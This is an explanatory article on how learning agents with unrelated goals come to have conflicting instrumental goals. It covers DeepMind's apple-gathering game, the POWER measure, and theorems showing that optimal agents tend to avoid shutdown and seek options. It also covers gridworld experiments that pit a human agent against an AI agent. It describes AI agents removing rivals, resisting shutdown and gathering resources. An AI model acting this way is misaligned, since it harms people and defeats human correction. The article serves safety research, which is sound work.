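# How agents trained with unrelated terminal goals come to have conflicting instrumental goals

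## Terminal goals, instrumental goals and agents that learn together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own reward. These agents can come into conflict even when their designers gave them unrelated goals, because each needs space, time or materials to reach its goal, and whatever one agent takes or blocks is unavailable to the others. AI safety researchers study this effect because people may one day share the world with powerful AI systems whose goals differ from human goals without opposing them, and it is not obvious that such systems would be safe.

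*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple case, in which researchers at the AI company DeepMind put two learning agents in a computer game they wrote, where apples grow on a grid. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and nothing else affects its reward. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set number of time steps. When apples were scarce, the agents learned to fire at each other often, because removing the other agent let the shooter collect apples alone for a while.

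### States, policies and values

The apple game has all the standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The *state* is the full situation at one time step, including where the agents and apples are and whether any agent is out of play. An *action* is one of the eight moves available to an agent at that time step (stepping in one of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam or standing still). The *reward* is a number the agent receives as it plays. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. With a single agent, these parts form a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

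What the agent learns is a *policy*. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the rule the agent uses to select actions: for each state, the policy gives the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, and "over time" needs a convention about how much the future counts. The usual one is the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value, so the total that the agent tries to increase is

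r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The choice of γ strongly affects how much an agent values later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the apple agents' default, an apple ten steps away is worth about 0.90 of an apple now. At 0.9 it is worth 0.35, and at 0.5 less than 0.001. An agent with a low γ has a short planning horizon and will not wait long for a later gain.

The *value* of a state is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because of where it leads, as a doorway does when the food is in the next room.

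A *Markov game* puts several agents into the same process. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as a generalisation of the Markov decision process, as Farina recounts in *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024). Every agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function. All of them act at the same moment, and the next state depends on the whole combination of actions. For two agents with policies π₁ and π₂, the value of state s to agent i is

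Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σ γ^t · rᵢ(s_t, a₁, a₂) ]

where E stands for the average over chance, the sum runs over all time steps t, and a₁ and a₂ are the actions that the two policies select at step t. (In the apple game each agent sees only a window of the grid around it, so its policy works from that partial view.)

In this formula, agent 1's value depends on agent 2's policy, π₂, because π₂ helps determine which states come next. This is true even though agent 1's reward function may contain nothing about agent 2. For example, a position beside the apples is worth less to agent 1 if agent 2 shoots than if agent 2 is peaceful. Agent 1 can therefore sometimes raise its own value through an action whose only effect is to limit what agent 2 can do.

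Two agents are partners if they receive exactly the same reward, and opponents if one's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. Agents with unrelated goals fall somewhere between these cases, and their rewards alone do not determine whether they will cooperate or conflict.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

A *terminal goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps achieve a terminal one. In the apple game, collecting apples is terminal and getting the rival out of the way is instrumental. The rival's absence is useful only if it means more apples for the agent, so it would have no value on a grid with more apples than either agent could ever pick.

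The instrumental convergence thesis is the idea that very different terminal goals lead to similar instrumental ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which has reason to resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. It also has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, since more of these helps with almost any goal, and its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in getting them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form, which is that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range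 of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and we don't say that people have a drive to file tax returns even though they have good instrumental reasons to file them.

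Agents with convergent instrumental goals do not necessarily conflict. Two agents may both find a map of the same maze useful, and both can have one. Their instrumental goals conflict only if one agent's having something leaves the other with less of it, or with less freedom to use it. In his chess robot example, Omohundro reasonably assumes that this is true of energy and matter, but the assumption has to be checked case by case. Bostrom noted that a latecomer may find that its competitors have already secured every resource within reach, and that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the convergence thesis in ways nobody fully understood. Much of the later experimental work studies that situation on a very small scale.

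### What "independent" goals can mean

When people say that two agents have goals with nothing to do with each other, they may have either of two arrangements in mind.

One sense of "unrelated" is statistical. Suppose that for every state of a small world, someone draws a random number between 0 and 1 as agent 1's reward, then independently draws another as agent 2's. Knowing all of agent 1's rewards wouldn't help you predict agent 2's. This independence is a property of how the rewards are drawn, so in any particular pair the two agents may still happen to favour the same corner of the world, or opposite ones. Over many pairs these coincidences cancel out, and the correlation between the agents' rewards is zero.

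The other arrangement is the one in the apple game. The designers gave each agent one rule, a point for each apple it collects, and neither rule refers to the other agent. But both agents collect from the same apples, and when one takes an apple, the other cannot have it until it grows back. Each agent's score therefore depends partly on what the other collects.

When two agents depend on the same scarce resource, their payoffs already conflict, so an experiment can show only whether, and under what conditions, learning leads them to fight. When their rewards are statistically independent, their terminal goals don't conflict. If the agents still come to value opposite situations, the opposition must arise from the way each agent's movements change the other's prospects. Independent rewards therefore provide a harder test of the idea that unrelated goals lead to conflict, and a positive result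 is stronger evidence for it.

Harris's *Summary of the sequence* introduces gridworld experiments in which two agents move about a board of cells and have statistically independent rewards. The apple game and the work that grew out of it use separately written rewards over a shared resource. Other experiments involve an assistant that serves one user while a bystander looks on, or language models that receive separate instructions. These are closer to the apple game because someone specifies each goal separately, but the goals do not always interact through a scarce resource.

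"Independent" also has a technical sense unrelated to goals. Leibo and colleagues call their agents "independent" learners because each treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about how the other learns. Two independent learners in this sense could have identical rewards.

### Useful, sought, represented

The sentence "The agent has an instrumental goal of removing its rival" is ambiguous, and the evidence needed to support it depends on how one reads it.

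Saying that an agent has an instrumental goal of removing a rival may mean only that the rival's absence would be useful to the agent. This is a claim about the environment and the reward, so a researcher can settle it without observing any agent, by calculating the most reward an agent could collect with the rival present and with the rival gone, and comparing the two. The gridworld studies generalise this with a measure called POWER, which averages over many possible goals.

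On a stronger reading, the trained policy causes the other agent's absence. This is a claim about behaviour, so Leibo and colleagues checked it by counting how often each agent fired while both were in play.

In the strongest sense, a goal is something an agent represents internally and plans towards. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy does this if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns one model of how the world changes and another of how much reward each situation brings. Before acting, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the predicted reward. If its reward model has come to represent some real outcome in the world, that outcome is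 PlaNet's goal in this sense.

An agent may never seek a useful state, either because it never came across that state in training or because it would lose more by reaching it than it would gain. A state that is useful for most goals may also be useless for the agent's own goal. Bostrom infers that useful states are likely to be pursued because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. This inference is plausible for a very capable reasoner but much less secure for a small network. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that agents will pursue power contains at least an element of truth but may have limited use for prediction, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

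An agent can also seek a state without representing it as a goal, and the apple agents may well be an example. Each ran on a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the agent's view of the grid and estimates the future reward from each action. It has no separate part that predicts what the other agent will do or where the apples will be. Leibo and colleagues point out that researchers regard this family of algorithms as a leading theory of habit learning in animals, and they restrict their interpretation to behaviour that arises "by habit". However, Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that networks without any built-in planner can develop something like planning in their weights, though they call the extent of this an important open question. Even so, a count of beam shots cannot establish that an agent had a plan.

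### How training produces a goal that nobody specified

It helps to follow the learning rule through a single hit. A Q-network's estimate, Q(s, a), stands for the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Training repeatedly nudges this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, s′. Early in training the agents act entirely at random, so the first hits are accidents. Suppose an agent happens to land the second hit and its rival vanishes. The reward r on that step is zero. But in the next state the agent has the apples to itself, and if it has tended to collect more in such states, their estimates are higher than those of states with a rival about. The estimate for firing goes up. Later the same thing happens one step further back, to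 the first hit, since it leads to a state where one more hit will do, and then to the turn that brought the rival into line. Value spreads backwards from the apples until it reaches actions that touch no apple.

The conflict is a side effect of what the designers specified, since none of them asked for shooting. When shooting yields more apples, training that teaches an agent to shoot is working correctly. The agent does not need to recognise an instrumental reason to shoot, as the superintelligent planner in Bostrom's account would, because the update rule makes shooting more likely when it leads to more apples.

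An observer who saw only the finished agents might easily conclude that they earn points for hits. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that an agent's goal must be whatever it is rewarded for. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which Langosco and others rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agents kept competently gathering keys they had no use for. Their behaviour suggested that collecting keys had become a goal in itself. The reward could not have prevented this, because in training "get keys" and "open boxes" called for much the same behaviour.

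Ngo and colleagues suspect that acquiring resources is especially likely to become a goal in its own right, because so many tasks require it that training may reinforce it directly. If that happened to an apple agent, it would keep shooting rivals even in an orchard with enough apples for everyone, and changing the apples would no longer remove the conflict.

The gridworld experiments avoid the problem by construction. Harris grants that reward is not in general what an agent optimises for, but treats the two as the same in these experiments because of how the agents get their policies. An algorithm called value iteration computes the best policy for each randomly drawn reward function, so the agents do not learn by trial and error. The reward function, environment and discount factor together almost always determine the policy completely, which leaves nothing in the agent's behaviour for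 another goal to explain. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about networks that learn from limited experience, where the learned goal can differ from the reward.

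## Measuring how useful a state is, alone and among other agents

A doorway is useful to someone looking for food, and equally to someone looking for the exit or a place to sleep. To compare states in this way, researchers need a number that does not depend on any single goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed one. They took the best that an agent could do from a given state and averaged it over many possible reward functions. For a state s and a discount factor γ, their measure is

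POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and V\*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that follows the best possible policy for R. E is the average over the reward functions under consideration, weighted by their probability. Roughly, POWER is high in states where an agent that did not yet know its goal would do well to wait.

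Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. Rewards from the next step onward have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), a total that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides by this total, turning the sum of future rewards into a weighted average reward per step. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

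The simplest case is a state that the agent can never leave. If the state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the agent receives that same reward at every step. The reward averages 0.5 across draws, so the state's POWER is 0.5 at every discount factor.

### POWER on a small grid

Suppose an agent moves around a three-by-three grid. At each time step it can go up, down, left or right, as far as the edges allow, or stay where it is. Each cell's reward is an independent random number, again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

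When γ is very close to 0, only the next step matters. The best policy is to move to whichever cell within reach has the highest reward, so POWER is the expected value of the largest of n random numbers, where n is the number of moves available, staying put included. The largest of n numbers falls below x only if all n of them do, which happens with probability xⁿ. Its expected value is therefore

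∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

A corner cell has three moves and a POWER of 0.75. A cell in the middle of an edge has four moves and a POWER of 0.80, and the centre has five and a POWER of about 0.83. Each further option adds less than the one before. Going from one option to two raises POWER by 0.17, but going from four to five raises it by only 0.03.

With γ close to 1, the agent loses little by walking to the best cell on the board and staying there. The POWER of every cell then approaches 0.90, the expected largest of nine random numbers, and the number of immediate moves hardly matters any more. The remaining differences between cells come from the time an agent takes to reach the best one. The centre has the highest POWER because no cell is more than two steps from it, while opposite corners are four steps apart.

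The gridworld experiments showed the same shift on larger boards. In a maze, an agent with γ = 0.01 had its highest POWER at junctions and its lowest at dead ends, with corridors in between. Its POWER was about the same at every junction. Two junctions offered the same number of moves, but one was at least ten steps from the far corner and the other was within seven steps of every cell. At γ = 0.99 this difference in position affected POWER, and the highest values clustered around the few cells near the middle of the maze. An irregular board of 220 cells gave the same pattern.

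A far-sighted agent in such a maze has high POWER everywhere and only slightly more at the centre. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can go from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by no more than 0.01. Each map of the maze scales its colours from the lowest to the highest value in that picture, so a bright spot in the middle can represent a small advantage. With a long horizon, large differences in POWER remain only where the agent cannot undo a move. On the nine-cell board, a trapdoor into an inescapable cell would reduce a patient agent's POWER from about 0.90 to 0.5.

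Turner and colleagues preferred POWER to an older measure called empowerment partly because γ has an explicit role in POWER. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes n steps later, defined as the largest possible mutual information between the two. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about in n steps. Someone has to choose n, and Turner and colleagues gave an example in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even.

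### What the power-seeking theorems prove

POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one included rewards an agent solely for being switched off, the "off" state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for results that hold for most ways of assigning rewards, which required them to define "most".

Their running example has an agent at a fork with three exits. One leads to shutdown, an inescapable state. Another leads to a room on the left with two cells that matter, where the agent can stay in one but must immediately step back out of the other. The last leads to a similar room on the right, where it can stay in either cell. With evenly spread random rewards, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. A cell in the right-hand room has 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random rewards. The cell on the left where the agent can stay has (2/3 + γ/2)/(1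 + γ), or about 0.58 for a very patient agent. Its POWER is lower because when the other cell has the better reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

Anything the agent can do in the left-hand room has a counterpart on the right if one relabels the cells. The right-hand room also lets the agent settle in the second cell. In the paper's terms, the options on the right "contain a copy" of those on the left. The relabelling must swap pairs of states and leave the rest unchanged. One may ignore any course of action that is never the single best one for any reward function, such as alternating forever between the two right-hand cells.

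Shuffling which state gets which reward turns any probability distribution over reward functions into a set of versions. The theorem is that if the options at state s contain a copy of those at state s′, then at least as many versions give more POWER to s as give more to s′, whatever the original distribution and discount factor. This holds because whenever a version gives more POWER to s′, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that gives more to s, and the swap never turns two different versions into the same one.

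A claim about what agents *do* needs further conditions. Turner and colleagues showed that going right also tends to be the optimal action if the agent can reach the states in the two rooms only by choosing left or right at this fork. Exact copies of this kind are rare in complicated environments, so they added a result for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future (the case γ = 1). Such an agent's average reward depends only on where it finally settles, which may be a single state or a repeating cycle of states. If one set of these long-run possibilities contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the remaining possibilities, optimal policies tend to lead to the larger set. They therefore tend not to lead to any particular resting state, including shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions make it optimal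 to avoid the ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

An optimal agent does not always move towards higher POWER. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages how much an agent could get across goals, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how often it is the best one. A state can therefore have high POWER even though moving to it is not optimal for most goals.

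POWER can also overstate an agent's abilities, because it uses the value of the best policy even if the agent has no way of knowing which policy that is. It would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery because some policy picks the winning ticket. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the value of the best policy with the value of the policy that the agent would actually use. Their example is an environment with five possible end states. Three are easy to reach, but the agent can reach each of the other two only through a single action out of an astronomical number. An agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states has 3/4, and one with full knowledge has 5/6. The same substitution is necessary when other agents are involved.

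Two later papers relax the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent need not play optimally. It only needs to be what they call retargetable, meaning that changing the inputs to its decision procedure, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple, and that these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and survival is better in the other four. In general, if each setting of the inputs that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set.

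The result does not cover a procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its inputs, and some real learning algorithms are nearly as inflexible. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. A deep Q-network, the kind the apple agents used, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms cannot make it go there. An algorithm that can explore the neighbouring rooms will stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which has the higher reward. From this they speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, and therefore more prone to seek power.

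Training shapes an agent's goal, so designers do not pick it at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) addressed this other gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They considered every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assumed that the agent learns one of these at random. Then they placed the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it could shut down but could not return to any state it had met in training. Training does not determine the rewards in this new region, so swapping them produces another reward function compatible with training. If shutting down is best under one such function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly. If there are n such states, at least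 n out of every n + 1 compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The proof needs rewards that are never negative and a high discount factor, but the random draw is probably the most questionable assumption, because a real training process may heavily favour some compatible goals over others.

All of these results count reward functions. Tarsney points out that they also assume the agent's goal is a discounted sum of separate rewards over time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about how any actual agent will behave from facts about shuffled rewards. More important for conflict, every theorem so far concerns one agent in a fixed environment. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but added that they did not yet formally understand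 if, when or why this happens.

### Why the formula fails with two agents

The value of a single agent's best policy is always well defined. When a second agent shares the environment, each agent's best policy depends on the other's. The natural way to make both policies optimal at once is to require a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Nash's theorem guarantees such a set of strategies in every finite game, if players may randomize their actions. But a game may have several such sets, and they can give an agent very different values.

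Suppose that two agents earn something only if they go to the same gate. At the north gate agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 1, and at the south gate agent 1 earns 1 and agent 2 earns 2. Both going north is an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by switching alone, and so is both going south. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses its own favourite gate with probability 2/3, and they often miss each other. The value of the game to agent 1 is 2 in the first equilibrium, 1 in the second and 2/3 in the third, and the rules of the game don't determine which of these should count as V\*. POWER averages over many combinations of reward functions, and many of these may pose the same problem, so the average has no definite value without a rule for choosing among equilibria.

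Researchers still have to design measures that avoid the problem of non-unique equilibria. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), for example, defines such a measure for people's power among several agents.

### Fixing the other players' strategies

Turner's first idea was to define power as the ability to get one's way against the best efforts of everyone else. This gives a single number, but it treats every bystander as an enemy, and Turner came to think that it was not quite right. Stavrianos used a simpler definition in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project Turner mentored. Given a strategy for every player, one player's power is how well that player could do by responding as well as possible while everyone else's strategy stays fixed.

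The setting is a Bayesian game, which is a game in which players may have private information. Each player first receives a type, which here stands for its goal. The types come from a joint probability distribution that all the players know. Then all of them choose an action at once, and each receives a reward that depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy σᵢ is player i's rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, given its type. Let σ be the full list of strategies and σ₋ᵢ the same list without player i's. If player i has type tᵢ and takes action aᵢ while the others follow σ₋ᵢ, its expected reward is fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ). Its POWER is then

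POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

where the average runs over the player's possible types. As in the single-agent formula, one takes the best result for each goal and then averages over goals. The problem of several equilibria disappears, because once σ is given there is only one answer.

Stavrianos's example is a team project in which you do not yet know what you will want from the finished work. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage whatever you want. Most teams are in between, with each member's aims partly overlapping yours.

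A drawback of this definition is that POWER now depends on the other players' strategies as well as the situation. A player has more POWER among incompetent rivals than among experts. Player i's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so a player who blunders has exactly as much POWER as one who plays perfectly against the same opponents. The definition also covers only a single round of simultaneous choices, with no states to move between. Stavrianos left the extension to games that unfold over time for later work.

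### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos used this definition to prove a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever their types and actions. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. For any type, a player's best action earns at least as much as the mixture of actions that its strategy actually prescribes:

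max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ E[ fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ], with aᵢ chosen according to σᵢ

Average both sides over the player's types. The left side becomes POWER(i, σ), and the right side becomes the reward that player i really expects under σ. Now add up over all the players. On the right is the expected total of everyone's rewards, and since the rewards total c in every possible outcome, the right side is c. Hence

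POWER(1, σ) + POWER(2, σ) + … ≥ c

The two sides are equal only if every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The proof also shows that any excess equals the sum of what each player forgoes by not playing its best response.

Matching pennies, a standard game in game theory, is a simple example. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 and player 2 loses 1. If they differ, the rewards are reversed. The rewards always add up to 0. Each player has only one possible goal, so there are no types to average over.

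Suppose both players always play heads. Player 1's best response is heads, which wins 1, and player 2's best response is tails, which also wins 1. Each has a POWER of 1, so the sum is 2, although the players could never both win. Player 2 loses 1 each time when it could win 1, and this difference of 2 is the amount by which the sum exceeds 0. If both instead choose at random with equal odds, each has an expected payoff of 0 whatever it does, and the sum is 0. Random play is the only equilibrium of this game.

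| Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | POWER of player 1 | POWER of player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads three times in four | Heads or tails at random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads three times in four | Always tails | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Heads or tails at random | Heads or tails at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stavrianos drew from the theorem a principle of "power-scarcity", by which one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. On this view, POWER becomes scarcer as agents grow more capable, because skilled players leave their opponents fewer mistakes to exploit. Two beginners at chess both have a great deal of POWER, since either could win easily by suddenly playing perfectly. Two perfect players have less because neither makes mistakes the other can exploit.

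However, better play makes POWER scarcer only if "better" means harder to exploit. Learning to beat the present opponent can have the opposite effect. The theorem establishes where the minimum total lies, but not that every improvement in play brings the total closer to it. In the second row of the table, player 2 chooses at random and earns nothing on average. If player 2 notices that player 1 favours heads and switches to always playing tails, its average reward rises to 0.5. But player 2 is now completely predictable, so player 1 could win every time, and the sum of POWER rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

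One commenter on Stavrianos's post found the result underwhelming. They argued that when not everyone can win, better play by some obviously leaves less for the rest, and they did not see what the formalism added. Turner replied that the intuition was familiar, just as people had believed in instrumental convergence before anyone proved theorems about it, but that researchers could now prove it with a notion of POWER that mirrors the single-agent one. Turner also admitted to wrongly expecting at first that the players' POWER in a constant-sum game would always add up to the same number. Two players who always show heads are a counterexample. The commenter became somewhat more positive after working through how the definition holds the other players' strategies fixed. The criticism seems fair for the general direction of the result but less fair for its exact form, since the double counting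 away from equilibrium surprised even Turner, who had proposed the definition.

Another reader found it strange that a group's total power should rise as everyone plays worse, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. This is less strange because POWER measures what each player could achieve if it alone changed its play. These possibilities need not be compatible, so their sum is not an amount the group could collect.

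The theorem's main weakness for the question of unrelated goals is its premise that the game is constant-sum. The players' rewards in such a game are opposed from the start, so it is unsurprising that their POWER is opposed too. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, describes such players as "maximally unaligned". At the other extreme are players who always receive the same reward. For that case, Stavrianos suspected, but did not prove, that the players' POWER would add up to the sum of what each could have in the best case. He suggested that later work might cover the range between the two extremes, perhaps using the correlation between the players' reward functions.

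Independent goals fall inside that range. If two people in separate houses each choose one of two lamps to switch on, with independent random rewards between 0 and 1 for each lamp, each person has a POWER of 2/3 whatever the other does. Neither can gain POWER by reducing the other's. If they share a room with a single socket, one person's choice can determine which options the other has left, even though their rewards are still independent. To study such interactions over many time steps, the gridworld researchers also held one agent's policy fixed while the other responded. One agent represented a human and the other an AI system.

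## Training two agents with unrelated goals

In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Harris and Simon Suo (username simonsdsuo) describe experiments with two agents on small boards of cells. Agent H represents the human and Agent A represents the AI system. In their series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, they ask whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with people by default.

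The smallest board is a three-by-three grid. Each agent has the same moves as the single agent in the earlier example, and both agents move at once. They can pass through each other and stand in the same cell, so neither can block the other. A joint state is one combination of the two agents' positions, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

Each agent, H and A, has its own reward function, a list of 81 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one for each joint state. H's reward for standing in the top left cell therefore depends on where A is. Whenever A moves, the rewards available to H change, which is how the two agents can affect each other even though they never touch.

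### Training H first and A second

The researchers carry out the following steps.

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for H and R_A for A.
2. Compute the best policy for H, given R_H, while A moves at random and chooses each available move with equal probability.
3. Freeze H's policy and compute the best policy for A, given R_A, against it.
4. Calculate the value of every joint state to each agent when both follow the policies from steps 2 and 3.
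5. Repeat with many new pairs and average the values.

In symbols, the two policies are

π_H(s) = the action a_H that maximises E[ V_H(s′) ], with A moving at random

π_A(s) = the action a_A that maximises E[ V_A(s′) ], with H following π_H

where s′ is the next joint state.

A game with a single move is enough to see what the order of training does. Suppose that each agent goes left or right, and that the draw has produced these rewards:

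| H goes | A goes | H's reward | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Left | Right | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Right | Left | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 | 0.4 |

H learns first, while A goes left or right with equal probability. H averages 0.6 by going left and 0.55 by going right, so it learns to go left. A then learns against an H that always goes left, so only the first two rows matter to A, and it goes right for a reward of 0.7, leaving H with 0.3. If H had gone right, A's best reply would have been to go left, and H would have received 0.5, but H settled its policy before A had learned one.

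A's rewards don't depend on H's. With a different draw, A would have gone left, and H would have received 0.9. H's reward in any one pair is partly luck, so the experiment has to average over many pairs.

### Why A learns last

The order of training represents two differences in speed. People learn much faster than evolution changes the natural world, so a person can treat nature as fixed while learning to live in it. Harris and simonsdsuo assume that a powerful AI system will learn much faster than people, so it can treat human behaviour as fixed. In step 2, A's random movement represents the time before anyone has built the AI system, when its components are part of the natural environment.

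The researchers also assume that people will have some influence over the AI system's goals. They represent this by drawing R_H and R_A from a joint distribution, which they can adjust to control how closely the two reward functions match. Drawing them independently represents the case where people made no special effort to give the AI system goals like their own.

This arrangement solves the problem of multiple equilibria because each policy is the solution to an ordinary single-agent problem. But it is very lopsided, since A learns with full knowledge of H's policy, while H never learns that A has a goal.

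The model therefore explains little about evenly matched agents. When a reader asked how it would treat a game of chess, the reply was that one would have to imagine a human playing against a superintelligent opponent. The same reader raised a harder case, in which two agents might want exactly the same house built and still fight over resources because neither can be sure the other would finish the job properly. The model cannot represent this worry, because A is certain of H's policy and H doesn't consider A's goals. The researchers accept that their setting is a better description of the limit, where AI systems learn incomparably faster than people, than of the period before it.

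In early tests, for which they published no data, Harris and simonsdsuo found that A's starting policy in step 2 also had a fairly strong influence on the results. If H learned against an A that always made the same move in the same situation, H tended to be easier for the trained A to exploit, presumably because H had prepared for only one pattern of movement. The published two-agent experiments all use a starting policy of random movement.

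### POWER for each agent

The average over pairs of reward functions gives each agent a POWER in each joint state:

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s) ]

Here V_H(s | π_H, π_A) is the value of joint state s to H when H follows π_H and A follows π_A, and V_A is the same quantity for A. (In their short recap of the first formula, Harris and simonsdsuo subtract R_A(s) where R_H(s) belongs. The slip would not change any of the results, because both rewards average 0.5.)

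The two POWER formulas measure different things, although they look alike. A's policy is the best reply to H's policy, so A's POWER is close to the kind that Stavrianos defined, except that A has the advantage of knowing H's exact policy in every pair. H's policy was the best one only while A moved at random, so H's POWER measures how well that policy does once A has been trained.

The researchers chose this definition because they wanted to know how a person would fare in a world dominated by a powerful AI system. But under this definition, H can have low POWER either because it is in a bad position or because it is in a reasonable position but unable to adapt. If H could learn again while A's policy stayed fixed, H's POWER would be at least as high and probably higher.

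### Measuring how far the goals agree

Stavrianos's theorem covered players whose rewards are directly opposed. The follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, started from the hypothesis that POWER becomes scarce in a way that depends on how well the players are aligned. It also identified an obstacle, which is that it was unclear how to define alignment for an arbitrary game. The gridworld experiments use a simple substitute, the correlation between the two agents' rewards:

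β = E[ (R_H − E[R_H]) · (R_A − E[R_A]) ] / (σ_H · σ_A)

where σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the two rewards. If the agents always have the same reward function, β is 1. If their reward functions are independent, β is 0.

An agent's goals can be unsafe for the other agent even when β is high. Suppose a world has 100 states, worth 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 to H. A's rewards are identical, except that the state worth 0 to H is worth 1 to A. The correlation between the two sets of rewards is 0.94. Yet if A can bring about any state and keep the world there, it will choose the state worth nothing to H. The correlation is high because it takes all 100 states into account, but a capable agent may spend nearly all its time in the one it values most.

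The researchers acknowledge this problem and say it makes correlation useless as a measure of alignment in any real application. It matters less in their experiments, because rewards that are either identical or independent don't systematically produce it.

### How to read an alignment plot

The second correlation, α, is between H's POWER and A's POWER across the joint states of the board. Averaging over the random reward draws gives each agent a single POWER at each joint state, whereas β is the correlation between the agents' rewards over the draws themselves.

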